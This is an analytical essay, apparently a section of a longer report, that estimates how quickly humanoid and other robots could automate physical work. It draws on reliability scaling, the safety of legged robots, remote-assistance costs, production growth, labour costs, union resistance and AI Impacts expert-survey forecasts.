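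A car can drive itself and still be several nines away from being ready for passengers. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It passed six of 14 tests of basic competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Matching that driver would require an improvement of about three nines, which would take between five and eight years at the rate Karpathy remembers from Tesla.

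His rule also gives a rough idea of how much work a robot company avoids when mistakes do little harm. Suppose a laundry robot takes two minutes to fold an item, the same time a car takes to drive a mile at 30 mph, and its owner is happy if it folds 99% of items well, which is two nines. A human driver is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, which is about five and a half nines per mile, and American roads have one death every 91 million miles, which is about eight. If every nine takes the same amount of work, driving needs roughly three or four times as much reliability work as folding laundry.

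This advantage is much smaller than the less serious consequences of mistakes might suggest. The variety of tasks would easily outweigh a three- or fourfold saving on each one, unless skills carry over well from one task to the next. Reaching 90% reliability may also take more effort for laundry than for driving, because cloth is difficult to handle.

Karpathy's rule is only an impression, though, and the long tail of rare problems suggests that it understates how hard the later nines are to reach, since engineers wait longer to see each rarer problem. If the later nines are harder to reach, robots that need only two or three have a larger advantage over cars.

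### From laundry to lifting patients

The advantage disappears in jobs where mistakes are expensive. Suppose refolding a shirt takes 50 cents' worth of someone's time. A robot that misfolds one shirt in a hundred then costs its owner half a cent per shirt in mistakes. Now suppose a fall costs a patient and a hospital $50,000. A robot that dropped one patient in a hundred would cost them an average of $500 per lift. To bring this down to half a cent, it could drop only one patient in ten million, which requires five more nines of reliability. The dollar figures are invented, but realistic ones would give a similar contrast.

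| Job | A bad mistake | Can someone put it right? | Does the cheap-mistakes argument hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | A crumpled shirt | Yes, in a minute | Yes |
| Moving crates behind a fence | A dropped crate | Usually, apart from the damaged goods | Yes |
| Loading parts into a machine | A jam that stops the line | Yes, but the factory loses production | Partly |
| Cleaning a home | A broken glass, or a collision with a child | Sometimes | Only if nobody is nearby |
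| Cooking | A burn or a fire | Often not | Barely |
| Wiring a socket | A loose connection that starts a fire months later | Only if an inspector finds it | No |
| Lifting a patient | A fall and a broken hip | No | No |

A robot that does wiring may get no sign that it has failed. It can see a crumpled shirt at once, try again and learn from the mistake, but it can't learn from a loose wire hidden behind a finished wall. Plumbers, mechanics and roofers also do work whose faults may show up much later, so a robot in those jobs can't rely on its mistakes being minor or on learning from them.

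The difference also affects how easily a company can prove that its robot is ready. If a robot folds 300 items without a mistake, which takes ten hours at two minutes an item, the rule of three lets the company say with 95% confidence that it gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong. If hospitals demanded no more than one serious fall in a million lifts, the company would need three million lifts without one. A thousand robots lifting 20 patients a day each would take 150 days, and a nurse would probably have to stand beside each one. Like a self-driving car company, the maker of a care robot therefore needs a large fleet before it can show that the fleet is safe.

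Carers make mistakes too, and a hospital might reasonably accept a robot that dropped patients half as often as its staff. But experience with robotaxis suggests that the public would judge the robot more harshly than the staff.

### When the power goes off

Cars have a safety advantage over walking robots because their four wheels keep them upright even when the motor is off. In most emergencies, a car's software can therefore brake and stop, although stopping isn't always safe, for instance on a freeway or a railway crossing.

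Industrial robots have a red emergency button that cuts power to their motors, as safety standards require. Pressing it makes a factory arm safe, but it would make a two-legged robot collapse, possibly onto the person who pressed it. Brooks describes how his former company solved a milder version of this problem with its Baxter and Sawyer robots, which had arms but no legs. When someone cut the power, the arms could have dropped onto a worker, so the engineers designed a circuit in which current from the falling arm's motors acted as a strong brake. He thinks something similar may be possible for walking robots, but says somebody still has to invent it. A robot could also kneel before switching itself off, but that takes a second or two and requires working motors.

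Falls can be dangerous even while the power is on. People have springy legs that store energy in their tendons as they walk, but most humanoids have stiff legs and powerful motors. According to Brooks, makers mostly use a version of a late-1960s method that keeps shifting the robot's body so that its weight presses down within the area of its feet. When the robot starts to tip, the motors use a lot of energy to steady it. The legs push this energy into the ground within a fraction of a second if the correction works, but if it fails, they swing freely at high speed and can injure anyone they hit.

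Larger robots are much more dangerous when they fall. A robot that is twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that its motors have to supply at least eight times as much energy. A fall releases 16 times as much energy, because the heavier body also drops twice as far. If the centre of a 70-kilogram robot drops by 80 centimetres, it releases about 550 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight falling from nearly six metres. Someone who feels safe beside a child-sized robot at a trade show may not be safe beside a full-sized one. Makers can build lighter robots, but those can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-sized robot when it is walking.

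Legs also turn ordinary breakdowns into safety problems. The loose cable in some of Agility's Digit robots made them fall over, whereas it would have stopped a wheeled machine. Overheating, which forces Unitree's G1 to rest after 15 minutes of work or less, is a similar problem. A robot can sit down before its motors get too hot, but not when it is halfway up a staircase or supporting a person.

A wide, heavy base with wheels avoids most of this. It stays upright without power, although it can still tip if the robot lifts something heavy too high or too far out. Simpler machines can also be durable. Brooks reports that one Sawyer ran for 35,236 hours, or about 17 years of eight-hour working days, in an Oregon factory before it shut down in late 2025. He expects most robots that people call humanoids to have wheels eventually. They would be safer, but stairs would limit where they could work.

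The existing safety rules for industrial robots were written for machines that are safe when their motors stop, but a walking robot can fall over when that happens. By 2025 a working group at ISO, the international standards body, was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. For now, makers can follow the older rules by fencing the robot in, as Agility does with Digit. In a comment below Brooks's essay, which appeared in September 2025, someone apparently from Agility called the company's plan for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure within 24 months "a conservative timeline". That implies late 2027. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative "until they are not". He once stood too close to a Digit when it fell and hasn't gone near a walking one since. He predicts that walking humanoids will still be too dangerous to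 stand beside in 2036 unless somebody develops a new kind of mechanism.

His prediction may be too pessimistic, because he is extrapolating from present designs and many companies are now working on the problem. But more training data alone won't solve it, because a heavy robot can still hurt someone when it falls, even if better software makes falls rarer.

### Paying people to help

Robotaxis reached their present safety record with human support, and robots will probably need it too. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 showed how relying on that support can go wrong. Waymo said in a statement, which Brooks reproduces, that it had its cars ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment, and kept the rule as the fleet grew. When the requests piled up, Waymo paused the service, had the cars park, and returned them to their depots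 in waves so that they wouldn't block emergency vehicles. It then began updating the cars' software to give them information about power cuts and let them proceed more decisively.

A company can't plan its staffing from the average number of requests for help. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes a minute. About 17 people could handle this if the requests were evenly spread. If a power cut makes every car ask once every three minutes, the company needs more than 330. Brooks worries that an earthquake would be worse, because it could cut the phone network when the cars most needed it, and Waymo's helpers would have their own families to look after. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. Brooks objects that this gives extra work to people who will already have too much to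 do in a disaster.

Remote help also works only when there is time for it. A car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in five seconds, so it has already passed through the roadworks by the time a person has looked at the pictures and answered. This may be one reason Waymo has responded to its freeway problems by taking cars off freeways altogether, voluntarily from May to July 2026 and again in November after California's ban.

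Most robots can wait longer for an answer, so the main question is the cost of help. Figure's Helix 02 demonstration had about 15 actions a minute, or 900 an hour. Suppose a robot works at that pace and does half as much as a person, each failure takes a remote helper two minutes to fix, and helpers earn $20 an hour and are never idle.

| Success per action | Failures an hour | Robots per helper | Cost of help for an hour's worth of human work |
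|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 | 3 | $12 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 33 | $1.20 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 333 | $0.12 |

At 99% reliability, help would cost more than half of the wage that the robot is supposed to save, before counting the cost of the robot. Raising reliability to 99.9% would save $10.80 an hour, but going from there to 99.99% would save only another $1.08. A company whose robots make cheap mistakes therefore has little reason to pay for the second improvement, while a car company has to go well beyond 99.99%. This is the best economic argument that driving is harder to automate than many manual jobs.

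The argument assumes that a person can fix the failure from a distance. A remote helper can guide a gripper back to a dropped towel, but can't lift a 70-kilogram robot off a kitchen floor or reconnect a cable in its leg. A technician in a warehouse with 50 robots could do this within minutes, but would spend most of the day driving if the robots were in 50 different homes. If each visit cost $100 and a household robot needed one a week, the visits alone would cost $5,200 a year.

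## From a working robot to a replaced workforce

If a company unveiled a humanoid tomorrow that could do most physical jobs as reliably as a trained worker, people would still be doing nearly all of that work a year later. Someone would have to build, install and maintain the robots, and persuade employers and governments to accept them. AI would affect the pace of this rollout much less than it affects the robots' skills and reliability.

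### Brooks's four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks argued that many bad forecasts come from confusing four processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | How long he thinks it takes | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 20 years from a new idea to solid laboratory demonstrations, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from the first model in 1943 to their success at labelling images in 2012 |
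| Hype | No fixed length, but it can take hold within a year | "AI agents", which went from nothing in mid-2025 to advertisements all over San Francisco's buses |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix, begun in 1969, whose descendant Linux won over Microsoft only in 2012; self-driving cars since 1987 |
| Change to the whole economy | More than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

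Building a capable humanoid would complete only the research. By Brooks's figures, a robot that was ready in 2027 would become common some time after 2047 and would not transform the economy until at least 2077. He thinks people forget that supply chains and customer support still have to be built once a product works. The night before he wrote, a Waymo had dropped him somewhere other than his house, even though he had spent more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support. AgiBot, which sells more humanoids than anyone else, similarly told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production and maintaining it for years are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

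Some technologies have spread much faster than Brooks's figures suggest. Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and companies sold about a billion smartphones in 2013. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users within three years. In China, plug-in cars rose from about one in 20 new cars in 2020 to nearly half in 2024. Existing habits and equipment made all three much easier to adopt. People already replaced their phones every few years, ChatGPT ran on devices they already owned, and plug-in cars used the same roads and driving skills as other cars. A new technology's share of sales also rises well before its share of use, and at the end of 2024 plug-ins still made up only about 9% of the vehicles on Chinese roads.

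The plug-in car is probably the best of these comparisons, because it is heavy, expensive and hard to make. If a humanoid could take over a job without any change to the workplace, as its makers hope, it might spread nearly as fast. If each customer had to rearrange the building and retrain the staff, Brooks's 20 years or more would be a better guide.

A reader suggested to Brooks that these cycles are getting shorter, so what once took 20 to 50 years might now take ten. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone in his examples had made too. This reply is weak, since he offered no evidence that the cycles have stayed the same length, and smartphones and plug-in cars suggest that some have shortened. His figure of 50 years for the whole economy is harder to dismiss, because none of the fast examples replaced a large share of human labour within a decade.

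### From 50,000 robots a year to 100 million

The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). For the whole year, Counterpoint Research (2026) expects over 50,000, about three times the 2025 total.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of the year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted 22,000 and Smart Analytics Global 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. IDC figures in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) imply a world total of about 24,000. Manufacturers also disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, whose humanoids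 all have legs, objects when AgiBot includes robots on wheels, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). These differences hardly matter for a long-range forecast, because the highest count is less than twice the lowest, a gap of less than one doubling.

The car industry makes somewhat under 100 million vehicles a year. Starting from 50,000 robots in 2026, annual robot output would have to double 11 times to reach that scale, since 50,000 × 2¹¹ is about 102 million.

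The number of robots in use matters more than the number made in one year. Roughly 3.6 billion people have jobs. The table is based on the assumptions that two billion of them do mainly physical work, that each robot lasts ten years, and that output stops growing once it reaches about 100 million robots a year.

| | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Output reaches 100 million a year | 2037 | 2048 |
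| Robots in use by then | 205 million | 340 million |
| Share of physical workers replaced, at one robot per worker | 10% | 17% |
| 500 million robots in use | 2040 | 2050 |

A robot that worked at human speed almost around the clock could do the work of about four people, so 500 million robots could do all two billion jobs. If each robot replaced only one person, making 100 million a year would never be enough, because robots that last ten years would wear out as fast as factories replaced them once a billion were in use.

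The starting point of 50,000 is generous, because most of these robots perform, guide visitors or collect data. Counterpoint found that only 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Interact Analysis estimated that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 had gone into real-world use, mostly in small trials (Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026)). Smart Analytics Global puts the share for "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70% (WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026)), but "commercial" presumably includes the guides and shop robots that Counterpoint lists separately. If we count only robots for factories and warehouses, the industry starts from about 9,000 a year, and the dates for 100 million move to about 2040 and 2053.

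Shipments are currently growing faster than either column assumes, but most analysts expect them to slow. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million robots a year by 2030 and IDC (2026) slightly more, which would mean doubling about every 15 months. The research firm Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035, according to Gizmochina (2026). That would mean doubling every 19 months, and is a tenth of what yearly doubling would produce by then. The baseline scenario in *Humanoid Robots 2026*, by the consultancy Roland Berger, reaches 100 million a year in 2050. Musk is far more optimistic, and has said that Tesla alone could be making a million a year by 2030.

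Conventional factory robots show how slowly demand can grow for a machine that already works. Companies installed 542,000 of them in 2024, a little more than double the number ten years earlier, according to *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal*, from the industry's trade body. If humanoid output doubled every year, humanoids would outsell these robots by about 2031.

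Waymo's cars already work well, so its growth is another useful check on how quickly a working robot spreads. Its fleet doubled in about a year, from about 1,800 in August 2025 to roughly 4,000 in October 2026. But Liberal.gr's *Waymo* puts it at around 3,000 in December 2025, so most of that growth came in the first four months. At the pace since then, the fleet would take two years to double. To reach the 20,000 cars that Stumpf says it wants by the end of 2027, Waymo would have to double its fleet every six months. It has just borrowed $5 billion to pay for expansion. Six years after opening to the public, Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week, about as many as Uber provides in half an hour.

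### What an hour of robot work costs

Robots are getting cheaper quickly, but the fall in Unitree's average price overstates the progress in manufacturing because the company now also sells smaller models. The average price of its humanoids fell by 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025, the Hindustan Times reports. Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, all of them the full-size H1, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The smaller models it has introduced since then include the G1, from 85,000 yuan, and the R1, from 29,900 yuan.

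Unitree also took a smaller share of each sale as profit. 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演*, gives its gross margin on humanoids, the share of the price left after production costs, as 88% in 2023 and 63% in 2025. The average production cost therefore fell by only 16%, from about 73,000 yuan to 61,000. Unitree could still cut prices a good deal further, since it makes a robot for about $8,500 and sells it for $23,000.

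Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the machine accounts for only about $20 of every $100 that companies spend on deploying robots. Most of the rest goes on safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment (Jacobs, in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*). His estimate covers robots in general. Humanoids might avoid some of this expense because they weigh less, but a heavy one that can fall on someone may still need a fence.

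The cost of getting a robot to do as much work as a person does in an hour is

((price + installation) / lifetime hours + hourly repairs + hourly supervision) / speed

where speed is 1 for a robot that works as fast as a person. Two sets of assumptions give very different answers:

| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the robot | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| Installation and safety | $25,000 | $240,000 |
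| Working life | 5 years | 3 years |
| Hours worked | 16 a day, 300 days a year | 8 a day, 250 days a year |
| Price and installation, per hour | $2.08 | $50.00 |
| Repairs, per hour | $0.52 | $6.00 |
| Supervision, per hour | $0.61 | $6.67 |
| Speed compared with a person | 80% | 50% |
| **Cost of an hour's worth of human work** | **$4** | **$125** |

The robot's price in the good case is close to Unitree's average. In the bad case, the price is within the range of $30,000 to $130,000 that Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* (2026) gives for comparable foreign robots, and the installation cost follows Kelkar's ratio. Annual repairs cost 10% of the robot's price in the good case and 20% in the bad one. A supervisor earning $20 an hour looks after 33 robots in the good case and three in the bad one, as in the earlier estimates for robots that succeed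 at 99.9% and 99% of their actions. The bad case totals $300,000 per robot, the same as the average for Agility's order for 1,000 robots.

Cheaper robots would do little to lower the cost in the unfavourable case. Even if the robot were free, the work would cost about $105 an hour, because the customer would still pay for installation, repairs and supervision. Running the robot for 4,800 hours a year instead of 2,000 would help much more, lowering the cost to $60 an hour. A company with one shift a day and an awkward building therefore has little reason to buy, even if a rival that runs day and night is saving a lot of money.

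Whether a robot is cheaper than a worker also depends on the worker's wage. Hyundai's largest union says its members earn an average of 100 million won ($68,000) a year (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*). For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, this is $34 an hour, far above the robot's hourly cost in the favourable case and far below it in the unfavourable one. The union argues that a robot would need only maintenance after purchase, but this leaves out installation and supervision. In poorer countries, many farm and building workers earn less than $4 an hour, so even the favourable robot would be too expensive to replace them. Automating all labour would therefore require costs well below any in the table.

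### Could AI compress all this?

Forecasters who expect AI systems to take over research think robot production will grow much faster than these calculations assume. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which factories make a million new robots a month in 2028, partly by converting car plants. That is 12 million a year, a rate that production would not reach until 2034 if it doubled every year from today's level.

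Converting car plants to build humanoids is a reasonable idea. A full-size humanoid weighs about 60 to 90 kilograms and a car about 1.5 tonnes, so 100 million robots would need about a twentieth as much material as the same number of cars. Car companies also know how to make motors, batteries and metal parts in huge numbers. In January 2026 Musk said that Tesla would clear its Model S and Model X lines in California to make room for Optimus.

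The usual precedent is the Second World War, when American car companies switched to making weapons. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, and the later planes were much bigger. Output doubled every year on average, with the government paying and little regard for cost. Humanoid makers would have to keep doubling output every year for 11 years to reach 100 million robots. AI systems might organise the work better than wartime planners did, but the car industry's current plans are much more modest. Hyundai, which is taking full ownership of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to be able to make up to 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year (auto motor und sport's *Atlas als Hyundai-"Kollege"*).

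Faster thinking would help most with designing hands and motors, writing control software, laying out factories and planning how a customer should use the robots. People now spend years on these steps, so the time saved could be very large.

Long-term reliability is harder to speed up. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, proposes a rule that robots need more than ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to become cheap and work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each further nine of reliability. A skill that robots first demonstrated in 2026 would then reach 99.9% after 2036 and 99.99% after 2046. This is much slower than the pace Karpathy remembers at Tesla, though Brooks's rule also includes the time needed to make robots cheap. A large fleet would find common faults sooner than Brooks's small ones did, but even a fleet of 10,000 can't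 reveal the faults that appear in a robot's fifth year until some of its robots are that old.

Mining could also limit robot production. If each robot used three kilograms of rare-earth magnets in its motors, building 100 million robots a year would require 300,000 tonnes of magnets, which is roughly the world's current annual output. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2021 that mining projects had taken more than 16 years on average to get from discovery to production. AI systems might design motors that need fewer magnets, and mining companies can open deposits they already know about, so the delay could be much shorter than 16 years, though it is unlikely to shrink to a few months.

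The claim that AI will speed up deployment is therefore strongest for the first few million robots, which existing factories could build with existing supplies of materials. It is much weaker for the hundreds of millions needed to replace most physical workers.

### Law and public resistance

A robot that is ready, affordable and in stock may still not be deployed. Robotaxis have a good safety record but keep meeting opposition. In June 2025, people protesting against immigration raids in Los Angeles set fire to several Waymo cars. In February 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, dropped a plan to allow paid robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support among legislators. Besides California's freeway ban, Waymo has faced investigations by two federal agencies into how its cars behave around school buses, as Liberal.gr reports.

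Despite all this, Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in less than two years. Opposition has mainly affected where the company can expand. Similarly, Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin while it lacked the permits to run a driverless service in California.

Robots in factories are more likely to meet resistance from the people whose jobs they might take. In January 2026 Hyundai's union said that "not a single robot" could enter the production floor without an agreement. About 87% of members later voted for industrial action, in a dispute that affects around 40,000 workers. According to auto motor und sport, this is the car industry's first known dispute in which humanoids are a central issue. The workers fear that Hyundai will not hire replacements for people who leave and will gradually give their jobs to robots.

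Replacing workers only as they retire would be slow. If 3% of the workforce retired each year, it would take nearly 17 years to replace half of it, even with perfect robots available from the start. But the company can also expand elsewhere. Hyundai plans to use Atlas first at its new plant in the American state of Georgia, and the union already complains that production is moving there from Korea.

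Governments may instead speed up adoption. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 supports humanoid robots, and its start-ups receive massive state help, according to Fortune (2026). A country with an ageing workforce may welcome machines that would cause strikes elsewhere, so the first places to replace many workers may not be those with the highest wages.

### Specialised machines may get there first

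Employers can automate work with specialised machines instead of waiting for humanoids. Factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025 and now have five million in use, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, which work outside factory production, and 117,000 of these moved goods. Estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 20,000. Robotaxis are specialised machines too, with the driving system built into the car rather than a humanoid at the wheel.

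From 2028, Toyota may put about 400,000 new robots into its own group's factories and those of its main suppliers, at a cost of around a trillion yen ($6 billion to $7 billion) a year (Világgazdaság's *400 ezer új kolléga érkezik a Toyotához, egyikük sem kér fizetést* (2026)). Some will be humanoids, but many will replace old industrial robots or carry parts around by themselves. Toyota has had seven of Agility's humanoids at a Canadian plant since April. It is also developing its own robot, Eley, which moves on wheels and has two-fingered grippers instead of hands.

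Jacobs also quotes Max Goncharov, chief technology officer of the robotics company RemBrain, who predicts that humanoids will do only "a tiny layer of tasks in factories". He may be too dismissive, because a humanoid that can switch between five jobs might be worth more than a faster machine that does one. But IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* points out that humanoids will have to match conventional automation on speed, energy use and maintenance costs. The humanoids that load parts at ZhaoFeng still take more than twice as long as a skilled worker.

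Competition from specialised machines could keep humanoid sales well below 100 million a year and still speed up the automation of labour. A forecaster who counts only humanoids would miss the warehouse workers replaced by wheeled carriers and the taxi drivers replaced by Waymos. Specialised machines make the most sense where the same task is repeated thousands of times a day. Hardly any tasks in plumbing, home care or small building repairs are repeated that often, so employers there have few automated alternatives to a general-purpose humanoid.

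## Dated forecasts for single jobs and for all work

Several groups have asked experts when machines will be able to do particular jobs and when they will be able to do every job. The number of years between the two dates is the closest thing we have to a measure of how much harder general labour is to automate than driving. Sales forecasts don't give these dates, because they only estimate how many robots companies will ship.

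### From one job to every job

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times. In the first survey, in 2016, their combined forecast gave even odds that machines could drive trucks by 2027, work in retail sales by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It gave even odds that all occupations could be automated by 2138, 111 years after truck driving. But when AI Impacts asked other researchers about all *tasks* instead of all occupations, their combined date was 2061, 34 years after truck driving.

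The 2027 forecast for automating truck driving is almost due, and it looks too early. Truck drivers go wherever the freight goes, in nearly any weather, so automating the whole occupation would require something close to level 5 driving, which nobody has yet.

The third survey, of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, produced a similar split (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee within ten years, and to install the electrical wiring in a new home after 17 years, in about 2040. Their date for all tasks was 2047, and their date for all occupations was 2116. House wiring would therefore come about seven years before all tasks and about 76 years before all occupations.

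AI Impacts published its newest results in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. Each year below is when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey taken | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
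| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates are now much earlier than in 2022, but the gap between them is still longer than most careers. The newest answers are two years old and predate the attempts by Physical Intelligence's robots at Holson's household tasks. Only about 10% of those invited took part. The survey's organisers think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants.

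Forecasts for single occupations changed by different amounts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. With the most extreme answers left out, researchers in 2023 expected AI research to be automated about 22 years sooner than researchers in 2022 had, surgery six years sooner and retail sales three and a half years sooner. Their forecast for truck driving hardly changed. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it seems to have changed researchers' expectations for AI research much more than for driving. One reason may be that they already expected driverless trucks fairly soon, so that date had less room to move.

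### Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" are decades apart

In the survey, "high-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour requires machines that could do the same for every occupation. In all four surveys, the date forecast for full automation is more than 50 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. It should be no later, because an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

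AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce this result. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the difference, but they suggest several possibilities.

One possible explanation is that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This could explain some of the delay, but it could explain all 69 years only if a large share of the researchers expected a disaster.

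The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before people gave a date for all occupations, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This pushed them to apply the containment argument, that machines can't do every job until they can do the hardest one. People asked about all tasks got no such reminder, and they may not have thought of the argument themselves. One sign of this is that another group of respondents gave 2050 as the date when AI could solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, three years after the date given for all tasks. A three-year difference between separate groups could be chance, but forecasts fully consistent with containment would not put any single task later than all tasks.

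Grace and colleagues also suggest that the word "occupations" may make people think of physical work, while "tasks" may not. If this were the main reason, we would expect people to name manual jobs as the last to be automated, but mostly they didn't. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts and media with 39. Healthcare includes a lot of manual work, but construction, repair and cleaning aren't in the top five. The 2116 date is therefore mostly not a forecast about robots' manual skill, which makes it weak evidence for scepticism about humanoids.

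The researchers may also have put the hard jobs in the wrong order. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems in about 2045, five years after robots could wire houses. AI systems already write original proofs, but robots still can't wire houses. If desk jobs are easier to automate than the researchers thought, their date for all occupations could be much too late, unless manual jobs are harder to automate by a similar amount.

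The last possibility is that people gave dates for when employers would actually replace their workers, although they were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption". A survey can't easily prevent this. Someone who imagines a world with no human electricians will naturally include the years it takes to build the robots, change the building codes and wait for electricians to retire.

### How the wording and the arithmetic move the dates

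Asking the same question in a different way can produce very different dates. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the people asked about all tasks gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and the other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. This difference is larger than the change in the forecast between 2016 and 2023. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

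Analysts then have to turn three numbers from each person into a single forecast. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how they fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, with each step involving a judgement. For all occupations, the first step matters a great deal. Half of the respondents gave chances only for dates within the next few decades, so their forecasts for 2116 come entirely from the fitted curves.

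AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year, which gives a lot of influence to people who expect very late dates. Suppose 40% of researchers were certain that machines would do every job by 2050, and the other 60% were certain that this wouldn't happen before 2120. The average would stay at 40% for 70 years, and the published 50% date would be after 2120. A slightly larger first group could bring it forward to 2050. The 10% dates in the 2023 survey were only ten years apart, 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations, so the respondents asked about tasks and those asked about occupations disagreed much less about how soon full automation might come than about how long it might take.

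Other surveys have asked when machines could do most work rather than all of it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of paid human tasks that machines could do. The median forecast was a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068). The step from 90% to 99% was therefore expected to take as long as the progress from 2018 to 90%. This resembles the long tail in driving, with rare tasks in place of rare situations. Employers and workers would feel the effects long before the last task was automated, so for most practical purposes the date for 90% is more useful than the date for all work.

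Forecasts also sometimes move later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which new respondents gave 2060 as the date for machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks. Among people who had also answered in 2016, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The newest date, 2042, should be used with caution because the same profession was becoming more pessimistic seven years ago.

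### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. Its members are AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the most accurate 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

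Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and that the median expert expected that share to reach 20% by the end of 2030. Members of the public expected 12%.

For the experts' forecast to come true, driverless rides would have to increase roughly 22-fold in four years, doubling every 11 months. Waymo was providing about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024. If that was nearly all of the 0.27%, Americans were taking about 55 million ride-hailing trips a week, and 20% of them would be 11 million. Waymo now provides about 500,000. At its present number of rides per car, 11 million rides a week would take almost 90,000 cars. Waymo's rides have doubled only about every 14 months since late 2024, and its fleet has grown more slowly still since December 2025. The forecast is possible if Waymo speeds up again or its rivals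 catch up, but it looks optimistic.

Even if the experts are right, driverless taxis will take ten years to go from Waymo's first public service to a fifth of the market. Robots that can do most physical jobs could likewise remain a minority of the workforce for a decade. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore easily give dates ten years apart, if one is predicting when robots will be able to do the work and the other when they will be widely used.

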